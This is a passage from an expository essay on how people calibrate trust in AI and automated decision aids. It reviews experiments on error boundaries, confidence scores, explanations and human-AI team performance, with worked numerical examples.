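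When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 per cent of people chose it for everything and 55 per cent found the best plan. When it appeared as a neutral "black box", 15 per cent chose it for everything and 73 per cent found the best plan. Choosing the AI for everything was a small mistake, because it still gave 13.2 successes on average. The mistake was also understandable, because after someone had tried each solver on 15 blue problems, the standard error was about 16 percentage points, larger than the 12-point gap they had to detect. But both groups faced the same odds, so the results alone don't explain why the mistake was more than twice as common with the more human-like AI.

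Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar pattern among parents who read real exchanges with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were more reasonable misunderstandings than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. Trust fell 75 per cent further after the less reasonable mistakes than after the more reasonable ones, and fewer parents asked for a link to the chatbot (39 per cent, compared with 49 per cent).

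Dreyfuss and Raux think this inference is mistaken because most of Dewey's answers are very useful. The parents who gave up on it may well have missed out on useful answers. But a strange error could still be a stronger sign of incompetence than a sensible one. To find out, researchers would have to compare many chatbots and see whether those that make strange errors also make more errors overall.

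*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found less evidence that people judge a tool more harshly for errors on easy tasks. In the experiment, 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. The researchers had planted one, three or five errors, either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. They bid an average of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

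These bids are low, given that the tool had just succeeded nine times out of ten. A person who cared only about her average winnings would bid 50 cents times her estimated chance of success, so a bid of 27 cents implies an estimate of 54 per cent. Participants had to write the instructions themselves at this stage, and they may have doubted their own ability as much as the tool's.

The result doesn't rule out an effect of difficulty. The estimate is so imprecise that errors on simple diagrams might matter as much as two extra errors. Ratings of how useful AI is in general did fall slightly more after simple errors. Anthis and colleagues also point out that their pattern of errors was easy to notice. Someone who sees a tool fail on all the simplest diagrams and succeed on the rest can learn what it is bad at without concluding that it is bad at everything.

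People also carry expectations about a system between quite different kinds of tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. For every 10 points higher that people estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they estimated it 3 or 4 points higher at the start of the next. They then revised their estimates at about half the rate that Bayes's rule prescribes, so a mistaken first impression could last a while.

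Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would judge a system afresh on each task, but that seems too strict. If systems that are good at grammar also tend to be good at planning trips, a user who starts afresh ignores useful evidence. For every 10 points a user raises their estimate of a system's grammar, it would be about right to raise their estimate of its trip planning by 3 or 4, if the correlation between the two abilities across systems were 0.3 or 0.4 and the abilities varied equally. Someone who has used only one system can't know that correlation.

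Users make the same kind of inference when they use published benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, to predict how well an AI model will do their own work. Suppose two models have the same average score across many benchmarks, one because it is strong in mathematics and the other because it is good at summarising long documents. A manager whose staff mostly summarise reports would have no reason to prefer either model if she went by the average. She would learn more by trying both on a few similar reports.

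### Watching the process

Users sometimes see part of the process behind an answer, such as a mistake being corrected. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a university timetable in a simulation with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed an invalid course choice. In some, an AI assistant checked the choices, either at the adviser's request or automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable. Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake, but they did not trust the AI more for catching it.

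There may be good reasons for this, though it seems unfair to the AI. People probably expect software to know which courses are valid, so seeing it do so should barely change their opinion. The AI was also right to raise no objection in the versions without a mistake. Catching a mistake should still count for more than correctly raising no objection, because a checker that approved everything would also have raised none. With 157 people spread over six versions, the experiment could easily have missed a small rise in trust.

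Visible corrections are limited evidence of a checker's competence because they show the user only the mistakes it caught. Five corrections in a long report could mean that the checker caught all five mistakes, or only five of fifty. The corrections are much more informative if the user knows how many mistakes there were to find, perhaps because she planted some herself.

Users also see a system's requests for feedback. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had 107 people review a simulated face detector's results on 90 photographs. Some participants only marked each result right or wrong, while others also had to correct errors by deleting and redrawing the boxes around faces. The detector was right 80 per cent of the time throughout, but people who had redrawn boxes described how it had changed more negatively. Their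 trust and their estimates of its accuracy did not differ significantly from the other group's, although an earlier version of the study had found that corrections lowered both.

Honeycutt and colleagues think that people remember errors they have to correct. This is plausible, and it would mean that a user's impression depends on how much work each error causes as well as on the number of errors. Telling participants that the system would learn from their corrections made no detectable difference.

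The kind of task mattered too. On average, people's estimates of the face detector's accuracy fell over the session. When Honeycutt and colleagues used a program that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks, people thought its accuracy was rising, whether or not they gave feedback. Both systems' actual accuracy stayed at 80 per cent. The researchers suggest that a missed face is an obvious mistake, while the words that mark a passage as history are partly a matter of opinion.

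A request for feedback can help a user judge a system's competence if she knows why she is getting it. Some systems have people label the cases from which the model is likely to learn most, so such a request may mean that the model has seen few similar cases. It is little evidence of how well the system handles ordinary cases, and a user who judged the system only by the cases she was asked to label would probably underestimate it.

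## Knowing when the system will fail

A user who knows an aid's exact average accuracy can still use it badly, because she decides one case at a time and the aid is usually better at some kinds of cases than others.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as how closely a person's trust in an automated system matches the system's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and can lead to disuse.

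Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a clinic tries five programs that are right on 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of scans, and a radiologist expects them to be right on 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72 per cent. Her expectations are right on average, so she is neither too trusting nor too suspicious overall. But her resolution is poor, because her expectations rise by only four points across a 40-point range in accuracy, so she sees little difference between the best program and the worst.

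Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions or moments instead of the whole system. With high functional specificity, a radiologist might rely on the software to find lumps but ignore its estimates of breast density. With high temporal specificity, a user's trust rises and falls with the system's capability, including when that capability depends on the situation. The British railway signallers who judged their route-setting system good in normal running but poor during disruption had the beliefs that this kind of trust requires. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* showed low temporal specificity, because they trusted the displayed position as much after the receiver lost the satellite signal as before.

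People who trust automation highly do not necessarily trust it indiscriminately. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people with a more complacent attitude towards automation detected 53 per cent of a system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while less complacent people detected 19 per cent. The researchers had expected the more complacent people to miss more failures. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, though they think this needs more research.

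### One hundred cases

Suppose a user has 100 cases to judge, 80 of them routine and 20 unusual. Her aid gets 95 per cent of the routine cases right and 40 per cent of the unusual ones. On her own, she gets 80 per cent of the routine cases right and 70 per cent of the unusual ones. The table shows how many cases she can expect to get right under different policies.

| Policy | Routine cases right (of 80) | Unusual cases right (of 20) | Total |
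|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the aid | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Never follow it | 64 | 14 | 78 |
| Follow it on a random 84 per cent of cases | 74 | 9 | 83 |
| Follow it only on routine cases | 76 | 14 | 90 |

A user who knows that an aid is right in 84 per cent of cases, and so follows it in a random 84 per cent of them, does slightly worse than someone who follows it every time. To do better than both the aid alone and her own unaided judgement, she has to treat routine and unusual cases differently.

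How often a user relies on the aid is a poor measure of how well she uses it. Under the best policy, she follows it on 80 cases. She would also follow it on 80 if she relied on it for all 20 unusual cases and 60 of the routine ones, but she would then get only 81 cases right.

She doesn't need to recognise unusual cases perfectly. Judging an unusual case herself raises her chance of being right by 30 percentage points, while judging a routine one herself lowers it by 15. So she does better to judge a case herself whenever it has more than a one-in-three chance of being unusual. If she spots half of the unusual cases and mistakes a tenth of the routine ones for unusual, she will get about 86 right, still more than if she always followed the aid.

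The rule behind the example is to rely on the aid for the cases on which it is likelier than oneself to be right. If some errors cost more than others, or judging a case takes effort, the user should compare costs instead. She should follow the aid when

(1 − a) × Cₐ < (1 − h) × Cₕ + E,

where a and h are the chances that the aid and the user are right on this kind of case, Cₐ and Cₕ are the average costs of their errors, and E is the cost of the effort she saves by not judging the case herself.

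Suppose a user is wrong on 30% of unusual cases and the aid on 60%, and every error does 100 units of harm. Her own judgement would then do an average of 30 units of harm per unusual case, and following the aid would do 60. She should judge these cases herself unless the effort outweighs the 30 units of harm she would prevent. The best choice for routine cases can also depend on the kinds of error. Suppose the aid is wrong on 5% of them and she is wrong on 20%, but the aid's errors are missed cancers, which do 100 units of harm, and hers are false alarms, which do 1. Following the aid would do an average of 5 units of harm per case and her own judgement 0.2, so she should use her own judgement if it takes little effort, even though the aid is right more often.

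### Knowing one's own competence

The rule requires the user to compare the aid with herself, so she needs to know where she fails as well as where the aid does. Suppose she knows the aid's figures but thinks she is right on 97 per cent of all cases. She will never follow the aid and will get 78 right. If she instead thinks she is right on only 30 per cent of unusual cases, she will always follow it and get 84 right. She would get 90 right if she also judged her own accuracy correctly.

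A user deciding whether to rely on an aid can compare her trust in it with her confidence in herself. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2024) credits a 1994 paper by Lee and Moray with showing how trust and self-confidence relate to the use of automation. A user who distrusts an aid may still be right to follow it if she has even less reason to trust herself.

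A user also needs to know which of her own answers are likely to be right, not only how often she is right on average. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) emphasises metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones. Suppose the user feels sure about 50 of the 100 cases and gets 47 of them right, feels unsure about the other 50 and gets 31 right, and the aid gets 42 right in each half. If she keeps her own answer when she feels sure and follows the aid when she doesn't, she will get 47 + 42 = 89 right. She does almost as well as the user who could recognise unusual cases, and she doesn't need to know where the aid fails.

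That result depends on the aid's errors being spread evenly. Suppose the aid is instead right on all 50 cases she feels sure about and on only 34 of the other 50. Its average is still 84 per cent and her own accuracy is unchanged, but the same policy now gets 47 + 34 = 81 cases right, fewer than the 84 she would get by always following the aid. The policy's success therefore depends on how well the aid does on the cases she finds hard.

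*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a limit on combining answers from people or programs that give well-calibrated probabilities. Any method guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the least accurate of them must essentially always follow the same person or program, except when another is completely certain. Other methods may still do well in a particular setting, but knowing that they will requires information about how the parties' errors overlap.

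### Learning the error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases an aid gets right and those it gets wrong. They tested what makes this boundary easy to learn with a game in which online workers watched objects pass along a conveyor belt. A program called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. Workers could accept Marvin's verdict or press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right verdict earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80 per cent likely to be right.

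The researchers chose the rule for defects at random, and workers weren't meant to learn it. To score well, they had to learn where Marvin failed. Workers therefore didn't have to judge their own ability, and the game tested only what they learned about the aid.

Workers did learn when the decision aid, Marvin, would fail. For one worker, Marvin was wrong about small circles and right about everything else. She first learned to reject its verdicts on small red circles, but kept accepting those on small blue ones and losing money. She then learned to reject those too, but made another mistake on a small red circle. She seemed to realise only after this that colour was irrelevant. Most of her mistakes came in the first 45 rounds.

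Her early guess was reasonable. If Marvin's errors depend on two features, an error on a small red circle could mean that it fails on small red things, small circles or red circles. A second error, on a small blue circle, would leave only small circles. If the objects had ten features instead of three, the first error would fit 45 different pairs of features. This may be why workers' scores generally fell as Bansal and colleagues added features.

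Simple boundaries were easier to learn. Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles.

Workers also found it harder to learn when to trust Marvin if its failures were less consistent. In some versions, Marvin was wrong on only 85 or 70 per cent of the objects in the bad group and always right on objects outside it. The share of workers who made the best choice still rose with practice. When Marvin was wrong on 85 per cent of the bad group and 15 per cent of all other objects, that share stayed close to half.

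Workers may have learned the pattern in that last version despite the low score. Outside the bad group, accepting Marvin's verdict earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin was always right there. A worker who understood the pattern perfectly might have decided that a cent wasn't worth the risk. But Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying. They probably also removed some who tried but never found the pattern, so learning it may be harder than the results suggest.

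An aid that fails in a consistent pattern can look erratic to someone who can't see the relevant features. Suppose the mammogram software fails on images from one model of scanner. A radiologist who knows which scanner took each image can learn this quickly, but the failures will seem random to a colleague who doesn't know.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should sometimes accept a slightly less accurate model if users can more easily learn where it fails. The original aid is right on 84 of the 100 cases, but a user who can recognise unusual cases gets 90 right with it. Suppose another aid is right on 88 per cent of cases of either kind, and she can detect no pattern in its errors. Her best policy is to follow it every time, so she gets 88 right, two fewer than with the original aid.

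### When an update makes things worse

*Beyond Accuracy* summarises another experiment, in which Bansal and colleagues found that replacing a model with a more accurate one can make its users perform worse. This can happen when the new model makes errors on cases that the old one got right, because users have learned to trust the system on those cases. The researchers call an update backward compatible to the extent that the new model is still right on the cases the old one got right.

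Suppose an update to the aid in the example raises its accuracy on unusual cases from 40 to 95 per cent but lowers it on routine cases from 95 to 90. It is now right on 91 of the 100 cases, up from 84. A user who still follows it only on routine cases will get 72 of those and 14 of the unusual ones right, for a total of 86, down from 90. She would get 91 if she followed it every time, but she has to discover this first, and she may not even know that the aid was updated.

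Some updates lower performance even after users have adjusted to them. If accuracy on unusual cases rose only to 80 per cent, the aid would be right on 88 cases. The best policy would then be to follow it every time, so a fully adjusted user would also get 88 right, two fewer than before. The total would fall because the aid, though more accurate on average, would have lost some of its advantage on the cases where the user is weak.

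### Why rare failures are slow to learn

Suppose the user judges every case herself before seeing the aid's answer and later finds out who was right. On unusual cases, she is right 70 per cent of the time and the aid 40 per cent. Even with a gap this large, she would need to see about 17 unusual cases to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring higher on them than the aid. That would take about 85 cases if one in five is unusual, and about 3,400 if one in 200 is.

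A user may not see a rare type of case for a long time. If it makes up one case in 200, she has to see about 600 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The aid's average accuracy won't reveal the problem either, because getting every such case wrong would lower it by only half a percentage point.

These figures also apply only if she already knows how to sort the cases. In practice she must notice that a few scattered errors have something in common, and she may not think of the right grouping until she has seen several. By then she may have had years of good results, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had.

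### How often people beat both

Most experiments find that people do better with an AI system than without one, but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI outperformed people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but fell about 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

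That comparison is slightly harsh on the combination, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to have been helped by luck. The average also combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments that used the same design for different tasks. When the task was to recognise birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. Choosing at random between their own answers and the AI's would have given people a score between 73 and 81, so they must have had some idea of when to follow the AI. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent, the AI 73, and people with the AI 69. People would also score 69 if they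 followed the AI on a random 78 per cent of reviews and used their own judgement on the rest.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves. This is plausible, since someone who can barely distinguish a fake review from a real one will struggle to see when the AI has misjudged one. But people might show the same pattern because they tend to keep their own answers, which reduces their accuracy only a little when they are better than the AI and a lot when they are worse.

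Campagner and colleagues analysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. If we set aside cases where the clinician and the AI agreed at first, a clinician who rightly overrules the AI corrects an error, and one who wrongly overrules it introduces an error. The final decisions are therefore more accurate than the AI's only if clinicians are right more than half the time when they overrule it. They are more accurate than the clinicians' initial diagnoses only if more than half of the switches to the AI's answer are right.

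The combination beat both in three of the seven studies. The table shows percentages calculated from Campagner and colleagues' counts. Its last two columns cover only cases in which exactly one of the two was right at first.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Kept their own right answer | Switched to the AI's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 91 | 16 |
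| Heart traces (ECG) | 59 | 70 | 66 | 86 | 41 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73 | 83 | 78 | 85 | 37 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78 | 81 | 80 | 85 | 34 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 78 | 34 |
| Endoscopy, bowel lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 64 | 77 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 90 | 81 |

In the first four studies, the AI did better than the clinicians, and the two together did worse than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its errors, but their counts suggest a different explanation. In those four studies, clinicians who had been right at first kept their answer at least 85 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong. The clinicians' main failing was disuse, since they also kept most of their wrong answers when the AI was right. This fits the idea that people tend to stick to their own view.

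Clinicians behaved almost identically in the inflammation and colitis studies, accepting about a third of the corrections they needed. Clinicians using the AI outperformed both the AI alone and clinicians alone only in the colitis study, where clinicians alone were better than the AI. Whether a study finds a joint gain can therefore depend more on whether the people or the AI perform better alone than on how well people use advice.

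Some of the gain may not come from the advice. In the colitis study, the final decisions included 70 more right answers than the first ones. More than half of this improvement came from cases where the clinician and the AI had agreed at first, so a second look at the case could have produced that part of it.

Clinicians also accepted far more of the AI's corrections in the two studies that used real AI systems, on X-rays and bowel lesions, than in the five that used simulated ones. The studies differ in too many other ways to tell why.

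Newer AI systems have not changed the general pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the review. They also included only peer-reviewed work, so most of the systems were probably well behind those of late 2026. A stronger AI would be harder for people with AI to outperform, because they would have fewer errors to catch.

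People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the studies might explain this. Dividing the work means the user doesn't have to decide in each case whether to trust the AI's judgment or their own, but someone still has to know which parts each does better.

The experiments may have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study offered no practice and no outcome feedback, and the median number of cases was 30. If one case in five is unusual, a participant would see about six unusual cases and never learn whether their own judgment or the system's was right.

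Only ten of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback. In these, people with AI outperformed the better of the person alone and the AI alone by an estimated 0.12, while in the others they fell short by 0.17. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and the range for the difference just includes zero. The contrast was clearer among studies that also explained the AI's answers, where people with AI gained 0.30 with feedback and lost 0.31 without it. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so something else about these studies may have caused the difference.

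People and AI systems often make different errors, so combining their judgements can improve accuracy. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that combined doctors' and AI systems' diagnoses were more accurate than groups of either alone, because their errors tended to cancel out. Berger and colleagues note that such gains are well documented when researchers combine independent judgements statistically. The gains are much less reliable when a person has to combine the judgements in her head.

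### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Matching a user's overall level of trust to an aid's competence does not ensure that the user will rely on it when they should, as the 100 cases show. Many researchers assume that it does, and so treat calibrated trust as the goal of design. Lee and See's scheme allows for the problem, since a user whose trust is specific enough would trust the aid on routine cases but not on unusual ones. Comparing average trust with average accuracy does not test whether users make this distinction.

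Trust and reliance also don't always change together. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*. In the only one that deliberately introduced AI errors, people's reliance fell less than their reported trust. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system made users' confidence in its reliability more accurate but hardly affected whether they took its advice. Gegoff and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants used an aid more accurately when they saw more of its working, but their trust in it stayed the same.

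If users' behaviour and the calibration of their trust can each improve without the other, designers might do better to aim at behaviour directly. Fike and colleagues keep calibration as the goal but want researchers to measure whether reliance follows the system's performance. They mainly object to designs that try to maximise trust.

A more basic reply is that a user's reliance on an aid should not always fall along with her trust in it. Suppose she is right on 80 per cent of routine cases by herself, and the aid's accuracy on those cases falls from 95 to 85 per cent. She should trust the aid less but still follow it on every routine case, because it is still more accurate than she is. If its accuracy falls further, to 75 per cent, she should stop following it altogether. A study that finds reliance falling less than trust has therefore not shown that people are overrelying, unless it also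 measured how accurate they were without the aid.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that researchers largely measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in the same way. Some use how often people follow an AI's predictions as a measure of trust, while others use it as a measure of reliance. To test whether trust is appropriate, researchers typically vary how good the AI is and record how much people rely on it. This method can't show that calibrated trust leads to appropriate reliance, because it doesn't measure trust separately.

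This objection is about method, and researchers could meet it by measuring the two separately. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, designed a game for this purpose. Players sort puzzle pieces with a robot called Otto, choose what share of the work to give it, and report their trust in Otto and in themselves every 20 pieces. Otto sorts 20, 50 or 80 per cent of its pieces in time, depending on the round. The design puts trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales, which most trust questionnaires don't allow. But Otto never sorts a piece wrongly and is no worse at some kinds of piece than at others, so the game can't test whether players know when Otto will fail.

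Researchers don't agree on how to define the goal of appropriate trust. Mehrotra and colleagues found that some define it as a match between a system's perceived and actual performance, and others as a match between the trustworthiness of the person and that of the system. Two studies can therefore both report appropriate trust while using different definitions of it.

Benk and Sokol's main objection is that calibration makes sense only for well-defined decisions. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the recommendation was justified, but that is little evidence that she decided well. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask a more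 experienced hiker.

Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction between small-world problems, in which we know the options and the possible outcomes, and large-world problems, in which some of these are unknown or unknowable. Measuring calibration requires someone to judge whether the advice was correct. In a large-world problem, there may be no correct answer, and the user's goals may change as she talks to the AI. Benk and Sokol complain that many experiments avoid this difficulty by turning an open-ended problem into a small-world problem with a right answer.

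The hiker's tool was competent at finding the shorter path, but she needed help getting home safely. A user with functionally specific trust would rely on it for distances and look elsewhere for advice about storms. The usual idea of calibration accounts for her case well enough, as long as researchers specify the task before they assess the aid's competence.

Some defenders of calibration think it only needs a better formal basis. A 2024 framework by Guo and colleagues, for example, compares people's reliance with that of an ideal decision maker who knows how much each outcome is worth. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only once someone has defined the problem, which is often the hardest part. They don't reject calibrated trust for small-world problems, and reading a scan for signs of cancer is close to being one.

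Their objection is much stronger when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her job. She may not know what she wants from a new one, the conversation may change her mind about it, and she will never find out how the other choice would have gone. The recommendation therefore has no error rate that her trust could match. But the chatbot may also tell her what the new job is likely to pay or how much notice she has to give, and it can be right or wrong about those.

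## Helping users learn where a system fails

Designers have tried to help users tell an aid's good advice from its bad by showing confidence scores, explaining answers, disclosing limitations, teaching users where the aid fails, and prompting them to think before they see its answer. To judge any of these methods, researchers need to know how often users follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Suppose a user follows 80 per cent of an aid's right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. If a new display raises these figures to 90 and 70, she trusts the aid more but is no better at telling when it is wrong. If the figures become 80 and 40, she has learned to recognise some of its errors.

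A user's overall accuracy could rise because she has learned where the aid fails or because she follows it more often. If the aid is much more accurate than she is, anything that makes her follow it more often will improve her results, even a display with no information about where the aid fails.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the aid's estimate of the chance that a particular answer is right. It saves the user from working out which kinds of case the aid gets wrong, but it helps only if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones.

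Suppose two aids each get 75 of 100 cases right, and a user working alone gets 70 per cent of every kind of case right. The first aid shows a confidence score of 75 per cent on every case. The second shows 95 per cent on 60 cases and gets 57 of them right. It shows 45 per cent on the other 40 and gets 18 right. Both aids' scores match their accuracy, but the first aid's score doesn't show the user which cases to judge herself, so her best option is to follow it every time and get 75 right. With the second aid, she can follow the confident answers and judge the other 40 cases herself, which gets her 57 + 28 = 85 right.

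Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, work out how much a user can gain from such scores. She should follow the aid only when its score implies that it is likelier to be right than she is. Her accuracy is then

c × [a × m + (1 − a) × n] + a × (1 − m),

where c is her own accuracy, a is the aid's, m is the share of the aid's right answers that she rejects because their scores are too low, and n is the share of its wrong answers that she rejects. The part in square brackets is the share of cases she judges herself, and the last term is the share on which she accepts a right answer. For the second aid, m is 18/75 and n is 22/25, which gives 0.85 again.

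Scores can separate right answers from wrong ones even when the numbers are misleading. If the second aid showed 99 and 90 per cent instead of 95 and 45, a user who took the scores at face value would follow every answer and get only 75 right. Developers can often correct such scores by rescaling them, but rescaling can't help the first aid because its scores are all the same.

Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. After answering, they saw a simulated aid's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. They learned the right answer after each of the 100 trials. Working alone, they were right 55 per cent of the time. The table compares their percentage accuracy with the aid to what the formula predicts for someone who is right on 55 per cent of all cases, if the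 aid's scores follow the bell-shaped pattern Li and Steyvers assume.

| Aid's accuracy | Chance that a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one | Accuracy predicted by the formula | Accuracy people reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 50 | 66 | 67 |
| 66 | 76 | 71 | 69 |
| 66 | 89 | 76 | 73 |
| 66 | 99 | 82 | 78 |
| 55 | 99 | 77 | 78 |

People made good use of the scores, coming within about four percentage points of the prediction in every group. People with the least accurate aid did better than people with any of the first three, because they could tell from its scores almost exactly when to ignore it.

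Real aids rarely have scores this informative. The language models that Steyvers and colleagues tested earlier reached 75 to 78 per cent on the same measure. Developers may not often have to choose between accuracy and informative scores either. When Li and Steyvers examined 102 versions of older language models on a reading test, the more accurate versions also tended to have more informative scores, with a correlation of 0.84.

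Even informative confidence scores don't help if the user is also less accurate than the aid on the cases with low scores. Suppose the user in the first example is right on 90 per cent of the cases where the second aid gives high scores and 40 per cent of the others, so her average is still 70 per cent. If she judges the low-scoring cases herself and follows the aid on the rest, she will get 57 + 16 = 73 right, fewer than the 75 she would get by always following the aid.

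Showing a program's confidence seems to have helped people judge when to rely on it in a study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 people to guess from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. Participants gained 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 for each wrong one. They made their own guess first and could then switch to the program's. Without confidence scores, they switched about as often whether the program's confidence was high or low. With scores, they switched more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, even if they had to decide before seeing its answer.

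The confidence scores made people's trust vary with the program's competence from case to case, but people's final answers were no more accurate. People alone were right 65 per cent of the time and the program 75 per cent, and the program was more accurate than people at every level of its confidence score. The cases that were hard for the program were also hard for people. When the program's confidence score was high, people had usually given the same answer already, so they gained little from trusting it more.

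Users may also trust high confidence scores that are uninformative. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) warn in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that people often trust an AI system's answer more when it reports high confidence, even if the system is inaccurate on the task. They argue that systems should come with a measure of how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A hospital could use this measure when choosing software, but it would also need to know how well its own radiologists do on the scans for which the software reports low confidence.

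### Explanations

An explanation gives the user something to check besides the answer. If mammogram software shows which shadow led it to mark a scan, and the radiologist recognises that shadow as a fold of skin, she has good reason to reject the mark.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help in this way. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were favourable, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The aid was about as accurate as they were, so following it blindly would not have produced especially good results. Everyone with an aid saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most supported the aid's answer. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument for the answer. Each group had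 about 100 people.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the aid 84 per cent. People were right 89 per cent of the time when they saw the aid's answers and confidence scores, and 88 per cent when they also saw explanations. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the aid's answer whether it was right or wrong, so people's accuracy rose when the aid was right and fell when it was wrong.

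This result is unsurprising given how the researchers produced the explanations. For the logic questions, one of them wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at the same length. A reader who could find the flaw in an argument might still benefit, but the presence of a plausible argument was no evidence that the answer was right. The highlighting had a similar weakness. If a review praises a beer's smell and then complains about its taste, an aid that wrongly classifies the review as favourable will highlight the praise.

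Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce this one-sidedness by showing people the argument for a second answer when the aid was unsure. People then agreed with the aid less often in those cases, but they still had to find a better answer when they doubted the aid's, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

The book reviews were a partial exception. When the aid was wrong about these, people who saw explanations for its answers did about 5 per cent better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these errors were obvious to people, who may have learned from them to be wary. If so, the explanations may have helped less than the obviousness of the errors did.

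Earlier studies often found that explanations improved people's accuracy, but in the ones Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the aid was more accurate than the people using it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the aid 87 per cent, and people with the aid and its explanations 75 per cent. In such a study, an explanation that merely persuaded people to follow the aid more often would have raised their accuracy.

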